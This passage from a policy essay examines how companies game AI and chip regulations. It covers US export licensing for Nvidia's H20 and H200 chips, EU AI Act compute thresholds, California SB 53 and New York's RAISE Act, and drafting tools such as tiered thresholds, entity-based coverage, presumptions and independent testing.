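The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications for China. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. Otherwise they start from a presumption of refusal.

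These limits are far looser than the old ones, and the H200 is well within them. They are also harder to design around. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter has to explain any change in its specifications since launch. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of the shipments to US customers, so a chip made only for China couldn't be shipped there at all.

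These hardware limits did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Firms such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In November 2026 the government began requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and made such rentals harder elsewhere. TechSpot reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. A similar dispute over ownership arose in the spring, when the bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply Chinese-owned subsidiaries anywhere and officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China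 AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

A weakness of case-by-case review is that it gives companies a reason to try to influence officials instead of adjusting the chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market when the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent went ahead in August.

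### A precise rule or a broad standard

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* compares rules, such as "no more than 90 kilometres per hour", with standards, such as "no unreasonable speed". A rule takes more work to write because the drafter has to work out the right answer in advance, while a standard takes more work to use because every driver and judge has to work it out again. So a rule saves work overall when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as with CV sorters, and a standard does when cases are few and differ from each other, as with the most advanced models.

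The early chip limits were a pure rule, so Nvidia could tell exactly how much to cut from a chip to comply. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, tried to add a standard verbally. In December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could use it for AI, she would put it under export controls the very next day. Becher notes that she also said that month that US firms "can, will and should sell AI chips". A company could hardly tell from these two remarks which redesigns were acceptable.

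Tax law has a written version. Under the EU's 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, authorities ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, and if it lacks valid commercial reasons. A similar clause for AI could let an authority disregard an arrangement when:

- one of its main purposes was to obtain a lighter category
- it leaves the risk about the same.

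The second condition protects honest redesign. A vendor that deletes the ranking feature from its hiring software may have done so only to escape the high-risk duties, but the clause doesn't apply because applicants are safer. It would apply to what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer, where a company has an employee pass on the AI's advice, then argues that the product isn't an "AI system" because it no longer runs only on a machine or acts with any autonomy. If the employee adds nothing, the authority could classify the product as if the employee weren't involved.

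Article 80 of the AI Act uses the provider's aim to decide on a fine. This clause would use it to decide the system's category, even if the provider used a trick that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

Companies that want legal certainty would object to a general clause, with some justification. A small vendor can check a list by itself, but it might need a lawyer to predict how an authority will judge its purposes. Britain's 2013 tax clause covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must get an independent panel's opinion before using it. Tax officials can also calculate the tax saved, while an AI authority would have to show that the risk stayed the same, with no agreed way to measure it. A general clause would therefore work best as a backstop for blatant cases.

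### One large step or several small ones

Suppose the duties for systemic-risk models cost a developer €3 million a year (an invented figure) and all begin at 10^25 FLOP. A drafter could instead spread the duties over three thresholds.

| Design | Boundary (FLOP) | Duties that begin there | Yearly gain from staying just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10^25 | All of them | €3 million |
| Three steps | 3 × 10^24 | Reporting the compute and keeping records | €0.2 million |
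| | 10^25 | Risk assessment and outside tests | €1.3 million |
| | 3 × 10^25 | Stronger security and constant monitoring | €1.5 million |

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the training by just over 10% would bring it below the 10^25 threshold, but the weaker model would earn €2 million a year less in sales. If duties increase in a single step, the cut is worthwhile because it saves €3 million. If they increase in three steps, the cut saves only €1.3 million, so the developer trains the model as planned and accepts the duties.

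The smaller steps also give some developers a new incentive to game the rules. A developer planning 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up 70% of its training to get below a single threshold at 10^25, which would make no sense. With three steps, a cut of just over 10% saves it €1.5 million. There are also more thresholds to dispute, and because the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, a model's category can be unclear over a wide range around each one.

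The most useful step may be a lower threshold that only requires a report. At present a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify anybody, so the AI Office can't easily see whether models are clustering just under the line. Reports would show this. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* contains a much harsher version of this idea. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. The jump from monitoring to a ban is enormous, so a lot depends on the monitoring below 10^24.

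Some duties could increase gradually rather than in steps. For example, an authority could require a hiring tool's bias test to cover more cases as the number of applicants grows. Other duties, such as filing a notification, can't increase gradually because they either apply or don't.

### One criterion or several

Adding a second criterion can make a category easier to leave if the drafter joins the two with "and", or harder to leave if the drafter uses "or". The 2022 chip rule used "and", so Nvidia had to change only one number to get a chip out of the category. The EU's tier for systemic-risk models in effect uses "or", because the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs there and the Commission can designate a smaller one on other grounds. A low compute count therefore doesn't guarantee the lighter category.

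California and New York apply their strictest duties only to companies that meet both a computing test and a revenue test. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

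Both kinds of developer have to report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. Only large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could therefore train the most powerful model in the world and have only the basic duties. A start-up that earned $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would have only those duties until the end of 2028.

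The revenue test spares small firms, and it is hard to fake because accountants and tax officials check the same figure. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act used spending instead of revenue to determine which developers it covered. They had to have spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version also covered distilled models, which are small models that learn from a larger "teacher" model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version leaves them out. Still, a company gains less by keeping the teacher unreleased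 under the final version than it would under a rule that covers only models on the market. Anyone who has trained a teacher using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even without releasing it, and a large frontier developer has to manage the risks of using it internally.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would make a rule's coverage depend mainly on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Such a company might have to regularly disclose major new capabilities in the models it was training, storing or using. Nobody would need to decide whether an update counts as a new model, or whether the compute for synthetic data belongs in the total.

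Categorizing companies instead of models removes most of the ways to game the rules through compute, because using 10% less compute in a training run doesn't change the company's category. It also covers risks that don't belong to any one model, such as a spy stealing the company's training methods.

To get the lighter category, a company would have to split itself instead. Suppose a developer that spends $1.6 billion a year moves early training into one subsidiary and reasoning training into another, with $800 million each, and claims that neither reaches the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law already covers similar cases. Banking regulators look for common control, and labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a sham split would be obvious.

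That is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for partnerships. A cloud company might own 30% of a laboratory, pay for its chips and use its models without legally controlling it. New York's text helps a little because it counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. Large developers must also file a statement, and privately held ones must name in it everyone with a stake of 5% or more.

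Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a bigger objection, which is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, the companies to worry about may spend much less than $1 billion. They don't have a very good answer for that case. They also don't propose the approach for narrow tools such as CV sorters, where a firm with ten employees can rank as many applicants as a very large one.

### Fixed numbers or updated ones

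For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set them | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof, which the study took to mean frequently updated | 1.47 |
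| Training compute alone shouldn't decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be at least two compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts wanted updates and disliked a single compute threshold, but had no clear view on replacing it with two or more. Respondents in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The survey took place in autumn 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared, and did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good idea at all.

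SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, from January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature has to pass any change, so California will probably move more slowly than the European Commission could.

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal standards centre write and update a capability-based definition. Such a definition would track risk more closely than a compute threshold, but it would do badly on California's first criterion because a developer can't measure a model's capabilities before training it.

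Whoever updates a compute threshold also has to know whether to raise or lower it. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. The right direction for the threshold then depends on the aim of the tier, as with the EU's threshold.

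Sudden changes to a threshold are expensive for companies that relied on the old one. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion when the government halted H20 sales. Advance notice would have spared it some of that charge, but would also have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. Notice does less harm for software duties, so a drafter could publish each new threshold a year ahead.

### Who has to prove the category

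The EU already presumes the stricter category for models above the compute threshold. A drafter could do the same for uses, for example by treating all software sold mainly to personnel departments as high-risk until the provider shows otherwise. The maker of an interview calendar could use a specification and a short test to show that its product isn't high-risk, but the maker of a matching tool couldn't, because the tool ranks people.

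Under such a presumption, a provider would no longer gain by quietly deciding that its product is off the Annex III list, because it would have to file something to get the lighter category. The presumption would also reward testing, since a provider that hasn't tested its product would have nothing to rebut it with. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look.

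Providers of ordinary products bear the cost. If 400 harmless hiring tools each need a €5,000 file, their providers spend €2 million in total to show that the tools are harmless. That is bearable if each file spares the provider a six-figure compliance bill, but not if the file costs nearly as much as complying.

When a firm claims a less strict category, the rule's effect depends heavily on what happens if the authority doesn't answer. If the claim is then accepted automatically, an overworked office will let bad claims through along with good ones. If the product stays in the stricter category until the authority replies, honest firms have to wait, and small ones may run out of money first. A drafter could choose automatic acceptance after three months for ordinary software but not for the largest models, where a mistake would do more harm and there are few claims to review.

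### Independent classification

Under the January chip rule, a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must pick a sample from each shipment and test its performance. This takes the decision away from Nvidia, which profits from it. Independent testing works well here because a chip's speed is a physical quantity, so competent laboratories should get the same result. Outside review may be less reliable for deciding whether a CV search "evaluates" candidates, because competent reviewers may disagree.

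The experts in the survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. There may not be enough accredited auditors to do this. A California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft of SB 53, describes delaying mandatory audits until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. The law as passed doesn't require audits, but large developers must report how far they involved outside evaluators.

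The EU's 2017 medical device law required many manufacturers to get new certificates from independent bodies. Those bodies didn't have enough capacity to keep up, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep devices on the market. For AI, suppose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption for 5,000 systems a year and each review takes four days. Reviewing every system would take 20,000 working days a year, which would require about 100 full-time reviewers who understand both the software and the law. Reviewing a random tenth of the systems would require about ten.

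Reviewers who depend on the provider for their next contract may also become lenient. An authority could instead assign reviewers itself and pay them from a levy like the one in New York's law, which charges large developers a share of the cost of running the state office that oversees them.

### When arbitrage is useful

Some arbitrage is useful to regulators. The H800 showed within months that connection speed was a poor criterion, which officials might otherwise have taken years to learn. If many firms work to avoid a category, the category may also be too broad, and the products they keep out of it may be harmless.

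Boundaries can also push firms towards safer products. A vendor that removes ranking to escape the high-risk duties, or trains its assistant to refuse hiring tasks, has done what the law's drafters wanted. Even the H20 was partly a success of this kind, because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's processing power. A rule that punished every attempt to reach a lighter category would punish these changes too.

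But the authority can learn only from loopholes it hears about. Nvidia sold its chips openly, and their specifications were public. A firm that rewrites its brochure to avoid a category leaves no such public evidence, and applicants bear the risk until the authority finds out.

Tax law shows how a regulator can get information about a practice without banning it. Since 2004 Britain has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to report them to the tax authority, and reporting a scheme doesn't make it unlawful. An AI provider that moved a product to a lighter category could likewise file a page with its regulator on what it had changed in the code, the wording or the release. Few providers would file if doing so led straight to a fine, so the law would have to protect those that reported accurately from penalties until the regulator had replied.
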